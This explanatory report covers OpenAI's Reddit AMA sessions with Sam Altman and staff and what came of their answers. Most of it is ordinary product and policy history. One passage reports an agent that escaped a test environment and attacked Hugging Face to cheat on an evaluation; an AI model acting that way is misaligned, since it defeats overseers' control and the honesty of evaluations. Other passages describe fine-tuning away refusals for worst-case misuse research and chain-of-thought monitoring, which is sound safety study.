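# OpenAI's Reddit "Ask Me Anything" Sessions with Sam Altman and Staff, 2024–2025

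## October 2024: the first session and how the format works

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, held three public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, a website made up of thousands of discussion forums. They took place on 31 October 2024, 31 January 2025 and 8 August 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took part in all three, each time with a different group of colleagues. Reddit users call such an event an AMA, short for "ask me anything".

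People still quote the sessions because the answers are brief, dated and signed, and because a few went well beyond product news. In October 2024 Altman wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "achievable with current hardware". The term usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In January 2025 he conceded that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open source, a remark that Windows Central put in its headline. In August 2025 users pressed him to bring back a model that OpenAI had just withdrawn.

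The index on OpenAI's developer forum also lists Reddit AMAs with the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in September 2025 and around its DevDay conference that October. Altman had already taken questions on Reddit before October 2024, about the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave.

### How an AMA works

The hosts announce a time and the names of the guests, and open a thread. Users post questions as comments and vote each other's questions up or down, so popular ones rise to the top. The guests choose which to answer. They can skip the most popular question, and they may have moved on by the time a user posts a follow-up.

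OpenAI's notice for the January 2025 session, copied in the forum thread *Reddit AMA with OpenAI’s Sam Altman, Mark Chen, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan*, shows the usual arrangement. Six people would be online from 2 to 3 p.m. Pacific time. A link to a post on X served as proof of their identities. Users could ask about a new model or anything else, "within reason".

Guests type their answers live for an hour, so the answers run to a sentence or two, often without capital letters. NDTV's *Here's What OpenAI's Sam Altman Has To Say About New Innovations* (2024) reports that one user in October asked why every guest's name had capitals except Altman's, and a colleague replied that it was "sams vibe". Altman used ChatGPT to answer some questions, according to a Mashable report reposted as Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman had an AMA on Reddit* (2024), but the report does not specify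 which ones.

Short answers are also easy to misreport. NDTV reported that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, complained that ChatGPT's context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) was "way too small" compared with those of rivals. In the question-and-answer list in Neowin's *Sam Altman and OpenAI executives outline future plans in Reddit AMA*, the user makes that complaint, and the reply is only that OpenAI agrees and is working on it.

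OpenAI does not run either of the subreddits, Reddit forums with their own moderators, that hosted the first two sessions. The moderators of r/ChatGPT, the October venue, state in its description that they are not affiliated with the company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hits subreddit with copyright claim for using ChapGPT logo* reported that they once received a copyright complaint, apparently from OpenAI, over their use of the ChatGPT logo. Reddit does not verify who files such complaints, so its origin stayed unclear, and a day later OpenAI gave the moderators permission to use the logo. Despite its name, r/OpenAI, the January venue, describes itself as "an unofficially-run community", as reproduced on The Hive Index's *About r/OpenAI*.

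### OpenAI's ties to Reddit

OpenAI had much closer ties with Reddit the company. On 16 May 2024 the two firms announced a partnership that gave OpenAI access to Reddit's Data API, a live feed of posts and comments, to bring Reddit content into ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2024). Reddit would build new features on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI would buy advertising on the site. Counts and Ghaffary (2024) reported in *Sam Altman, leader of OpenAI and one of Reddit’s largest investors* that the deal also let OpenAI train its systems on Reddit's data. The companies did not disclose the price, but Google had signed a $60 million agreement with Reddit that January.

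The announcement disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder, that OpenAI's chief operating officer had led the deal and that its independent board had approved it. Altman had also led a $50 million funding round for Reddit in 2014, served briefly as its interim chief executive that year, invested another $60 million in 2021 and sat on its board until early 2022. When Reddit filed to go public, he was its third-largest shareholder, with 8.7 percent, according to Robison (2024).

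The day before the October session, Fortune (2024) valued Altman's 12.2 million Reddit shares at about $1.4 billion, after strong earnings had lifted the stock by 40 percent. Reddit (2026) did not name him among holders of more than 5 percent in its April 2026 proxy statement. This suggests he held fewer shares by then, since 12.2 million would have been about 6 percent of the total outstanding, but the filing does not show whether he sold any.

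Altman was therefore answering the public on a site in which he had a large personal investment and whose text OpenAI was paying to use. None of this is evidence that anyone steered the threads.

### Answers that events could test

The October session began at 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on the day OpenAI launched web search inside ChatGPT. Altman and Weil appeared with Srinivas Narayanan, vice president of engineering; Mark Chen, senior vice president of research; and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist. Shopifreaks' *Highlights from OpenAI’s Ask Me Anything on Reddit* (2024) lists Pachocki as a guest but credits none of its selected answers to him.

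Most users wanted release dates. Asked about GPT-5, the expected successor to the GPT-4 model of March 2023, Altman promised good releases that year but "nothing that we are going to call gpt-5", and GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025. His answer did not rule out a successor under another name, as Windows Central's *Sam Altman believes AGI is "achievable with current hardware"* pointed out. The press had been reporting rumours of a December release for a model code-named Orion, which Altman had dismissed as "fake news".

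Altman attributed the wait to a shortage of computing power. OpenAI was giving priority to o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer. He wrote that the models had grown complex and that "we can't ship as many things in parallel as we'd like to". NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while* led with that quote. OpenAI had so far released only a preview of o1. It said the full version would come "soon", and it arrived in December 2024. Asked whether it would keep developing both the GPT line and the o-series, OpenAI said it would and that it expected the two to converge, as they did in GPT-5.

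Weil similarly said that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was delayed because the company still had to perfect the model, prevent impersonation and find more computing power. Sora launched that December, but computing power remained a problem. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut Sora down, and The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) noted that it had used a lot of computing power relative to the revenue it brought in.

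A user's summary in the OpenAI forum thread *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024) also records claims that the cost of running models had fallen about tenfold in a year, and that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, cost around 2 percent of what the original GPT-3 had. Outsiders could compare the prices OpenAI charged, but only OpenAI knew what it spent to serve each answer.

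PPC Land credits Altman with predicting that the next development to feel like a giant breakthrough would be agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user instead of only replying. When asked whether ChatGPT would ever do things unprompted, such as message a user first, Weil called this "a big theme in 2025".

They were right about the direction, though OpenAI was forecasting its own product plans, which is easier than forecasting the field. It released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025, and a more general ChatGPT agent that July. By September 2026, it was presenting agents that, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), "can take on ongoing responsibilities". OpenAI says its personal agent, dots, can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

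The second, bolder forecast came when a user asked for a prediction for 2025. The answer was that AI models would "saturate all the benchmarks", meaning they would score so near the top of the standard tests for comparing models that their scores would no longer distinguish them. Taken literally, the prediction failed, because at the end of 2025 the leading models were still well short of full marks on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

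The forecast did much better as a guide to the trend. By December 2026, models had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025. Its weak point is the word "all", because researchers write new tests when models beat the old ones, so the list is never fixed. A forecast about named tests and scores would have been more useful.

### Sexual content for adults

One user asked about OpenAI's long-term plans for letting adults turn on sexual content. "We totally believe in treating adult users like adults", Altman replied, but he said that getting it right would take a lot of work and the company had more urgent priorities. He hoped to do it "some day" but gave no date. There have been more later developments on this subject than on any other he addressed in that session.

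OpenAI changed its written rules first, relaxing the Model Spec in February 2025 to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts, according to Fortune (2025). In a passage from the document that a user copied into the forum thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, OpenAI wrote that many people had asked for a "grown-up mode". It said it was exploring how to offer one while still forbidding sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

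In October 2025 Altman announced on X that OpenAI would allow erotica for adults, and again used the phrase about treating adults like adults. He said he was now confident that the company could keep minors out. When critics objected, he answered that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

OpenAI planned to launch ChatGPT's adult mode in December 2025, moved it to the first quarter of 2026, and then delayed it again without setting a new date. A spokesperson gave nearly the same answer as Altman had in October 2024, saying that engineers had "higher priority" work and that "getting the experience right will take more time" (TechRadar, *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*).

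In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web, drawing on that report, described several obstacles:

- Engineers had trained the models to avoid sexual content and found it hard to reverse this reliably. When they used data that included such content, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out.
- OpenAI estimated users' ages by software instead of checking identity documents, and in internal tests the software was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The report does not separate adults mistaken for minors, who would be annoyed, from minors mistaken for adults, who were the reason for the check.
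- Members of OpenAI's advisory board feared that users would form unhealthy emotional attachments.
- Some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to the company's name.

The concern about attachment also applies to Altman's October answer about people who used ChatGPT for therapy. He wrote that it was "obviously not a therapist" but that many people got value from talking to it, and he hoped someone would build something great. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The company told the Financial Times that it would study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding on adult mode, which it had announced in 2025. In September 2026 adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT continued to restrict explicit requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo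 para adultos* (2026), although OpenAI had not cancelled the idea.

### Answers that nobody could check

Asked about hallucinations, the false statements that models make in a confident tone, Chen called them "a fundamentally hard problem" because models learn from human writing and "humans sometimes confidently declare things they aren't sure about". A model trained to continue such text learns the confident tone whether or not what it writes is true. Mashable's reporter thought Chen was shifting the blame onto people. That seems a little unfair, since Chen was describing how the training works, but he left out whatever OpenAI's later training adds to the problem.

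Chen offered two remedies for hallucination. The first was citing sources, which models were getting better at and which ties an answer to a text that a reader can inspect. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Chen suggested that if the grader can detect a hallucination, training can reward the model for avoiding it. This requires a person or system that can tell whether an answer is true, and scoring that favours an honest "I don't know" over a lucky guess. Chen's reported remarks include no target or date by which to measure success.

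The day's most famous answer has the same problem. A user asked whether AGI was achievable with known hardware or would take something entirely different, and the whole reply was "we believe it is achievable with current hardware". Shopifreaks, NDTV, Windows Central and Mashable all attribute it to Altman. PPC Land credits Chen, probably by mistake.

In Altman's answer about AGI, "current hardware" could mean the kinds of chip that existed in 2024, in any quantity, or roughly the number of chips that OpenAI could then get. Windows Central set the remark beside a report that Altman's plans would require $7 trillion and 36 new semiconductor plants. The remark conflicts with that report only on the second reading, and the wording of the question, which contrasted known hardware with "something entirely different", points to the first. The answer gave no deadline and no definition of AGI, so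 if AGI has not appeared by a given year, Altman can reply that the hardware was adequate and the software was not. The answer is best read as a statement of the company's strategy, which was that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for a new kind of computer.

According to the forum summary, one answer was that a breakthrough in architecture, the basic design of a model, might help to achieve AGI, and that an existing model might propose it. The summary does not name the speaker, and the wording is its compiler's. It also does not indicate which model might do this, or how anyone would recognise the proposal as the breakthrough needed. The answer is an early and casual version of a serious idea, that AI could speed up the development of AI, which users raised with Altman much more directly in January.

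One question in the session, "what did Ilya see?", was a running online joke about some alarming discovery inside OpenAI. It referred to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and Pachocki's predecessor as chief scientist, who had joined other board members in dismissing Altman in November 2023. Altman was back within days, and Sutskever left the following May. Altman answered "The transcendent future" and praised Sutskever as a visionary whose early ideas had helped lead to o1. He neither confirmed nor denied that any particular discovery had alarmed Sutskever.

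## January 2025: the o3-mini session on DeepSeek, visible reasoning and fast takeoff

OpenAI's second session took place on r/OpenAI on 31 January 2025 and lasted an hour. The company had released o3-mini that day, a small, cheap reasoning model and the first available to free ChatGPT users. Altman, Weil, Chen and Narayanan returned from the October session, joined by Michelle Pokrass and the research lead Hongyu Ren.

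Most questions were again about products. Zvi Mowshowitz summarized many of them as "when do we get all the cool toys?" in *o3-mini Early Days and the OpenAI AMA*, an issue of his AI newsletter. Altman told one user he would like to lower the $20 monthly price of ChatGPT Plus over time. He told another that o3, the full-sized model behind o3-mini, would arrive in "more than a few weeks, less than a few months".

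Mowshowitz guessed that this meant about a month. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, after nearly eleven weeks, so Altman's forecast held. He had left himself a wide window and his own company chose the date, but the forecast was specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike most of his answers about AGI.

### DeepSeek and a smaller lead

Earlier that month DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. DeepSeek reported that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics, science and coding, and that it had cost far less to develop. DeepSeek's app went to the top of the US download chart (Sherrer, 2025, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on "The Wrong Side of History"*).

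A user asked whether DeepSeek had changed Altman's plans. He called R1 "a very good model" and said that OpenAI would build better ones but would "maintain less of a lead" than before. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) printed this separately from his remark about open source, which answered a different question. TechCrunch joined the two into one quotation, which Slashdot's *Sam Altman* reproduced. The combined quotation makes Altman seem to offer a new open-source strategy as his response to the shrinking lead, a connection he did not make himself.

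Altman did not say how large OpenAI's lead had been or how he measured it. Still, his admission deserves more weight than the accompanying promise of better models. OpenAI was reportedly preparing one of the largest funding rounds in history, so he had little reason to tell investors that rivals were catching up unless he believed it.

OpenAI had already responded on price. Companies charge for model output by the token, a short piece of text. According to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a million output tokens cost $60 with o1 and $4.40 with o3-mini. The same amount of output from R1 cost $2.19 on DeepSeek's servers and about $7 to $8 from American providers, which many organisations had to use because DeepSeek hosts its service in China.

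### Showing the chain of thought

R1 also put pressure on OpenAI over how much of its models' reasoning users could see. A reasoning model writes out steps before its answer, known as its chain of thought, which can include false starts and corrections. When OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, it hid this text and showed users a model-written summary instead.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave several reasons for hiding the chain of thought. The company hoped to monitor the hidden text, for example for signs that a model was manipulating a user. This required the model to be free to write whatever it was "thinking", so OpenAI could not train the chain to comply with its policies or to please anyone. The company did not want to show users the unfiltered text. The post also mentioned user experience and "competitive advantage", without explaining either.

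The software developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies training models on reasoning it had paid to develop, a practice called distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A full chain of thought gives a rival every step to imitate instead of only the final answer, and training a model to copy those steps is much easier than getting it to discover them. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison was still unhappy with the decision because he builds software on these models and wants to know what they are doing.

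OpenAI enforced the policy by threatening to ban users who tried to trick o1 into revealing its reasoning, according to *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025).

DeepSeek then released R1, which showed its whole chain of thought, and developers found this useful. In one of TechTalks' experiments, R1 gave a wrong answer, but the tester could see from its reasoning that the error came from the separate software that fetched the data. When o1 failed, he got a wrong answer and only a vague outline of its reasoning, which made the error very hard to trace. He judged o1 slightly better with messy data from the web, but preferred R1 for practical work because he could see what had gone wrong.

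When a user in the January session asked whether OpenAI would reveal its models' reasoning tokens, Altman promised "a much more helpful and detailed version" soon and added "credit to r1 for updating us". Weil wrote that OpenAI would not show the full text because doing so "leads to competitive distillation", but that power users wanted to see it and OpenAI would look for a balance. His explanation was much plainer than the phrase OpenAI had used in September.

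The change came within a week. On 6 February OpenAI gave free and paid users of o3-mini a longer account of the model's reasoning. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, was careful about what it was: "These aren't the raw CoTs but it's a big step closer", he wrote in a post that Mezha (2025) reproduced. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.)

A company representative told Jackson that OpenAI still processed the model's reasoning before showing it to users, simplifying complicated passages, removing "unsafe" ones and translating the rest into the user's language. TechTalks found the result very helpful. Its tester pasted in a messy file of share prices and asked what a portfolio would be worth if someone invested $140 a month in seven technology companies. He could follow how o3-mini picked out the right companies, split the money and looked up each month's prices.

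A good summary may be enough for checking a calculation like that, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model was doing. The display is an edited version of the raw chain, the text the model produced on its way to the answer, and users cannot tell what OpenAI cut. Even the raw chain is informative only if it reflects how the model reached its answer, which OpenAI's September document listed as an assumption. Editing the display does leave the original intact for OpenAI's own monitoring, so the new arrangement was consistent with the safety argument for hiding the raw chain.

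The representative told Jackson that the raw text stayed hidden because it was "hard to understand". That may be true, but of the two explanations, only the one Weil gave a week earlier accounts for why OpenAI would not offer the text to the power users who were asking for it. By July 2026 Altman sounded less concerned about copying. Long Yue reported in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* that Altman had said on a podcast that he would rather rivals did not distil OpenAI's models, but that it was not among his top ten worries because income from serving customers would cover the cost of training.

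### Computing power and the national laboratories

DeepSeek's low reported costs had made investors doubt whether AI companies needed to spend so much on data centres. OpenAI had just announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan with SoftBank and others to build data centres across the United States. Asked about Stargate, Weil wrote that "the more compute we have, the better the model we can build". In comments printed by Windows Central, he explained that OpenAI was expanding both the initial training of its models on huge amounts of data and the reinforcement learning that teaches them to reason, and that each needed more chips. Serving hundreds of millions of users also required more chips, he said, and agents that worked continuously would need still more.

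Altman made a similar claim in rough mathematical form in *Three Observations*, an essay he published on 9 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 units of computing power to 100 brings the same gain as going from 100 to 1,000. More computing power always helps, as Weil said, but each gain of the same size takes ten times as much additional computing power as the last. Whether the gain is worth buying depends on what customers will pay for it.

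OpenAI was less sure about that than Weil's answer suggested. In the July 2026 podcast, Altman recalled that in early 2025 the company worried its revenue would not keep up with its purchases of computing power. It expanded into consumer apps and media partly to put the chips to use, as Long Yue reported. Altman said this sounded absurd in hindsight, since the industry's revenue had grown faster than anyone expected.

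Weil also defended a new agreement to supply models to the US national laboratories, government research centres whose work includes nuclear security. A user worried that one hallucination could kill everybody asked, "Did you guys NOT see Terminator yet?" Weil replied that he had got to know the scientists and that there was no chance they would "just yolo some model output into a nuclear calculation". He wrote that they understood the models' limits, checked their work by experiment, and believed the o-series models would speed up work in basic science and national security.

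Weil's reply to the user's scenario is reasonable, since a scientist who tests a result before relying on it can catch a hallucination. But he was vouching for people he had met, and he did not describe any rule about what the laboratories could use the models for or who would check. D'Cruze (2025), in *CEO Sam Altman admits to OpenAI being on ‘wrong side of history’*, reported that Weil dismissed worries about the models helping to develop nuclear weapons. The reply that Windows Central quotes is about careless use and does not address whether careful scientists might use the models for weapons work.

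### Fast takeoff and the question about 2030

One user asked about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one, which then does the same. If each round went faster than the last, AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it, perhaps within months, and people would have little chance to test the new systems or correct mistakes. This is known as a fast takeoff. Altman replied that he found it "more plausible than i thought a couple of years ago" and that it was "probably time to write something about this".

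Altman did not elaborate. McKay, in *Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s Reddit AMA*, called the remark a notable shift from Altman's more measured earlier position. It was a shift, but nobody can tell how big, because the remark would fit a rise in his estimate from 2 percent to 5 as well as one from 40 to 80. He also did not say how fast a takeoff had to be to count as fast.

Another user imagined that by 2030 OpenAI had built a system that most people would call AGI and that outperformed the company's best engineers and researchers. The user asked, "Is there a plan beyond 'offer it on the website'?" Altman answered that the most important effect would be faster scientific discovery, which he believed did the most to improve people's lives. Narayanan expected agents that would work on people's goals in the background and check in when useful, and robots that could do practical tasks.

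Mowshowitz objected that these answers did not fit the one about takeoff. He argued that if scientific discovery included a fast takeoff, the consequences would be "rather more important than this", and Altman's framing would give people the wrong impression. He found Narayanan's picture plausible for some levels of AI ability, but thought it also failed to "take AGI seriously".

Mowshowitz overstated Altman's position when he wrote that Altman had just said scientific discovery "likely" included a fast takeoff. Altman had only called a fast takeoff more plausible than before, and someone can believe that and still think it improbable. A person with that view can sensibly describe the ordinary case when asked about the future.

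But this defence is hard to sustain in the user's scenario, where the system was already better than OpenAI's own researchers. Their job is to build better AI, so if the system sped up science in general, it would presumably speed up their work too, which is how a fast takeoff is supposed to begin. Altman also named a benefit when the user had asked for a plan. Mowshowitz's complaint seems fair on both points.

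### What Altman has said about takeoff since

*Three Observations* appeared nine days after the session but was not the piece Altman had promised, and he did not discuss fast takeoff in it. He wrote, "The world will not change all at once; it never does", and again suggested that faster science might matter more than any other effect of AGI.

He came closer that June with *The Gentle Singularity*, which opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In it he made the connection that Mowshowitz had found missing. He wrote that the most significant thing about advanced AI might be that people could use it to speed up AI research, and that the rate of progress would be very different if they could do a decade's research in a year or a month. He called the current situation "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Fortune (2025) pointed out that he meant researchers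 were using AI as a tool, not that AI was already improving itself unaided.

But he also expected the change to feel manageable to people living through it. He wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is one smooth curve. A smooth curve can still rise too fast for anyone to react, so this is reassuring only about the pace so far. Altman proposed solving alignment first (getting AI systems to act on what people want over the long term), then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He did not say what OpenAI would do if a takeoff began before alignment was solved.

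In February 2026 Altman went further than he had on Reddit. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* quotes him saying in an interview, "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought", and calling the prospect "stressful and anxiety-inducing". Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026) reports that he was speaking in New Delhi during an international AI summit. He also said that OpenAI's internal models were already speeding up its research.

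Altman has not been consistent about whether the singularity has arrived. In July 2026 he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the analyst Brian Jackson said the incident did not show that the singularity had arrived, because the agent was pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut it down. By December Altman was again saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". There is no agreed threshold for the singularity, so neither statement is very useful as a forecast.

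His view of what should be done about it has changed more clearly. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A week later, Altman said on a podcast that his confidence that OpenAI could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* that Altman wanted AI companies to agree on common limits to how fast AI improves itself, a conclusion he had reached with regret.

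In the same interview, quoted in Sanders (2026), *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Altman said such limits mattered more to him than letting everyone use new models before OpenAI used them for automated research. The user who asked about 2030 wanted to know whether there was a plan beyond releasing the system to the public. Nearly two years later, Altman agreed that there had to be one, though he and Brockman were still only proposing it.

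## January 2025 onwards: the remark on open source and the models that followed

The best-known answer of the January session was to the user lolzinventor, who asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights and publishing some research. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without going through OpenAI.

Altman replied, "yes, we are discussing", and said, "i personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". He wrote that OpenAI needed to "figure out a different open source strategy". But he added, in remarks Sherrer quotes, that "not everyone at openai shares this view" and that it was "also not our current highest priority".

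The news-agency report that Fortune published included both qualifications, but the headline omitted them. According to the headline, OpenAI "is" on the wrong side of history and needs a new strategy "after DeepSeek shock". Anyone who read only the headline would have mistaken Altman's personal opinion for a company decision.

Weil also replied, more cautiously, that OpenAI had released weights before and was "def considering doing more of it", with "no final decisions yet". His reply gave users the same news without judging what OpenAI had done so far. Neither man separately addressed the part of the question about publishing research.

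In the October 2024 session, a user asked why OpenAI had become more closed and whether powerful models would inevitably reach bad actors. According to Neowin, OpenAI replied that open source was important, but that offering models as a service gave it "an easier way to reach the safety threshold we want". It added that it would like to open-source more in future. This wish was therefore not new in January, but Altman now called the closed policy a mistake, and he did not mention safety.

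### Open source and open weights

Altman answered a question about weights using the term "open source", which means something different from open weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture by a researcher who has helped build open models, defines open weights as trained weights that anyone can download and run. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so other people can repeat the training or study how the data shaped the result. Someone who has only the weights can use and modify the model but cannot find out what data and code were used to train it.

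Few companies release more than a model's weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The January exchange was only about weights, since neither Altman nor Weil offered any training data or code.

### The arguments about releasing weights

One argument for releasing weights is that it allows outside scrutiny. Researchers who have the weights can examine a model's internal workings and repeat their experiments on a version that the company cannot change or withdraw. Before 2025, OpenAI had listed academic research on the internals of models among the benefits of open weights in a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency. Lambert adds the political argument that people have little reason to trust a single group to govern such a powerful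 technology.

Customers also want control. *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) includes two examples from Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks. A financial company may not want its customers' data to leave its own computers, and a manufacturer may want AI in factory equipment that has no internet connection. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, gave similar reasons in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, and also mentioned fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of a particular task.

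OpenAI also faced competition from DeepSeek and from Meta, whose Llama models were the best-known open ones in the West. Rao said that if OpenAI ignored developers who used open models, it would lose "influence, goodwill, and community innovation". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that open models would spread "democratic AI" while closed ones protected America's advantage and prevented misuse. Rao thought the company was "talking out of both sides", but Lehane's two claims are compatible if OpenAI opens only models weaker than its best. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do that, because a stronger open model would compete with the ones it sold.

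The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Once people have copies of the weights, the company can do none of this, and users can train away the model's safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI rewarded one of the company's models for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its other abilities.

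Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Anyone who has downloaded GLM 5.3 can keep using it this way, whatever its developer does.

The case against release therefore gets stronger as models become more capable. Most of the customers' reasons apply equally to less capable models, so a company can open some models and keep others closed.

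### Mowshowitz's objection

Mowshowitz thought Weil's answer was "totally fine" and Altman's "catastrophically bad". In his view, people who talk about the wrong side of history are predicting who will win and telling everyone else to join them, which is different from arguing that the winners are right. The prediction can also be self-fulfilling, since people may back open models only because they expect others to, and the winners then decide how the history is told.

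Mowshowitz also thought Altman had condemned a policy that OpenAI would have to keep. He believed that releasing its leading models openly would endanger human survival, ruin the company's business and damage national security, and that the US government would probably prevent it. He therefore expected advocates of open models to keep quoting Altman's words against him and to accept only "total surrender".

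The objection to the phrase is strong, because Altman gave no reason for his verdict, such as whom the closed policy had harmed or who would gain from a different one. Mowshowitz was also right that OpenAI would keep its best models closed, and OpenAI now has better grounds for doing so. In September 2026 it announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI published Astra's weights, it could not stop anyone from using that ability.

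Later events have weakened the claim that only opening everything would be enough. Altman had asked for a different strategy, which need not mean opening everything. Mowshowitz thought that releasing some past models would be good for OpenAI and the world, and suggested that the company could "do a little of that, as a treat". OpenAI did something close to this. In 2026, a user started the thread *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models* on OpenAI's forum and asked for a fairly small model distilled from GPT-5.5, not GPT-5.5 itself. One user's request is weak evidence, but OpenAI could grant it without giving away its best model.

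Mowshowitz's point about the government is harder to judge. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, but the government might tolerate open models in general and still object to the release of something like Astra.

### The release of gpt-oss

In February 2025 Altman ran a poll on X about OpenAI's next open project. He asked whether people would prefer a small model about as good as o3-mini or the best model that could run on a phone, and the o3-mini option won.

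On 31 March Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model within months, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. Goldman notes that the company had just raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. Altman promised not to do "anything silly" like banning services with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model. This was a dig at Meta, whose Llama licence had such a limit.

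In June Altman postponed the release to later in the summer, saying the researchers had done something unexpected and needed more time. In July OpenAI postponed it again, without a new date, because of security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

The models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, came out on 5 August, three days before the third Reddit session. Altman called them "the result of billions of dollars of research", as Fortune (2025) reported. Their Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use, modify and sell them. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025).

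| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (weights) | 117 billion | 21 billion |
| Parameters used for each token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Memory needed | 80 GB | 16 GB |
| Performance on common tests | close to o4-mini | similar to o3-mini |

Each layer of the models contains many small networks, called experts, but each token passes through only four of them, so the models need much less computation than their total size suggests. The larger model fits on a single data-centre chip. It beat o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released that April, on competition mathematics and health questions. The smaller model is roughly what the poll's voters had chosen, and it can run on a well-equipped laptop.

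People who run gpt-oss can also read its full raw chain of thought. In January, Weil had left open how much of its closed models' reasoning OpenAI would show. As with o1, OpenAI did not train the chain of thought to look acceptable, and it hoped outside researchers would use it to develop ways to monitor models. In one OpenAI example, the instructions forbid the model to say the number 5 in any form, but it writes "five" repeatedly in its reasoning while working out how to avoid the word in its answer. OpenAI advised developers not to show these chains to their users because they can contain false or harmful text.

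OpenAI published the weights and software for running the models. It withheld the training data, as Goldman had expected, so gpt-oss is open-weight but not open-source in Lambert's sense.

### Testing for worst-case misuse

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that refusal rates are a poor guide to what attackers could do after retraining the model. They therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing time but could not build such a model from scratch.

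After removing the refusals, they trained one version to do biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They compared the results with DeepSeek's R1 and other open models, and with OpenAI's closed o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level in its risk framework. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

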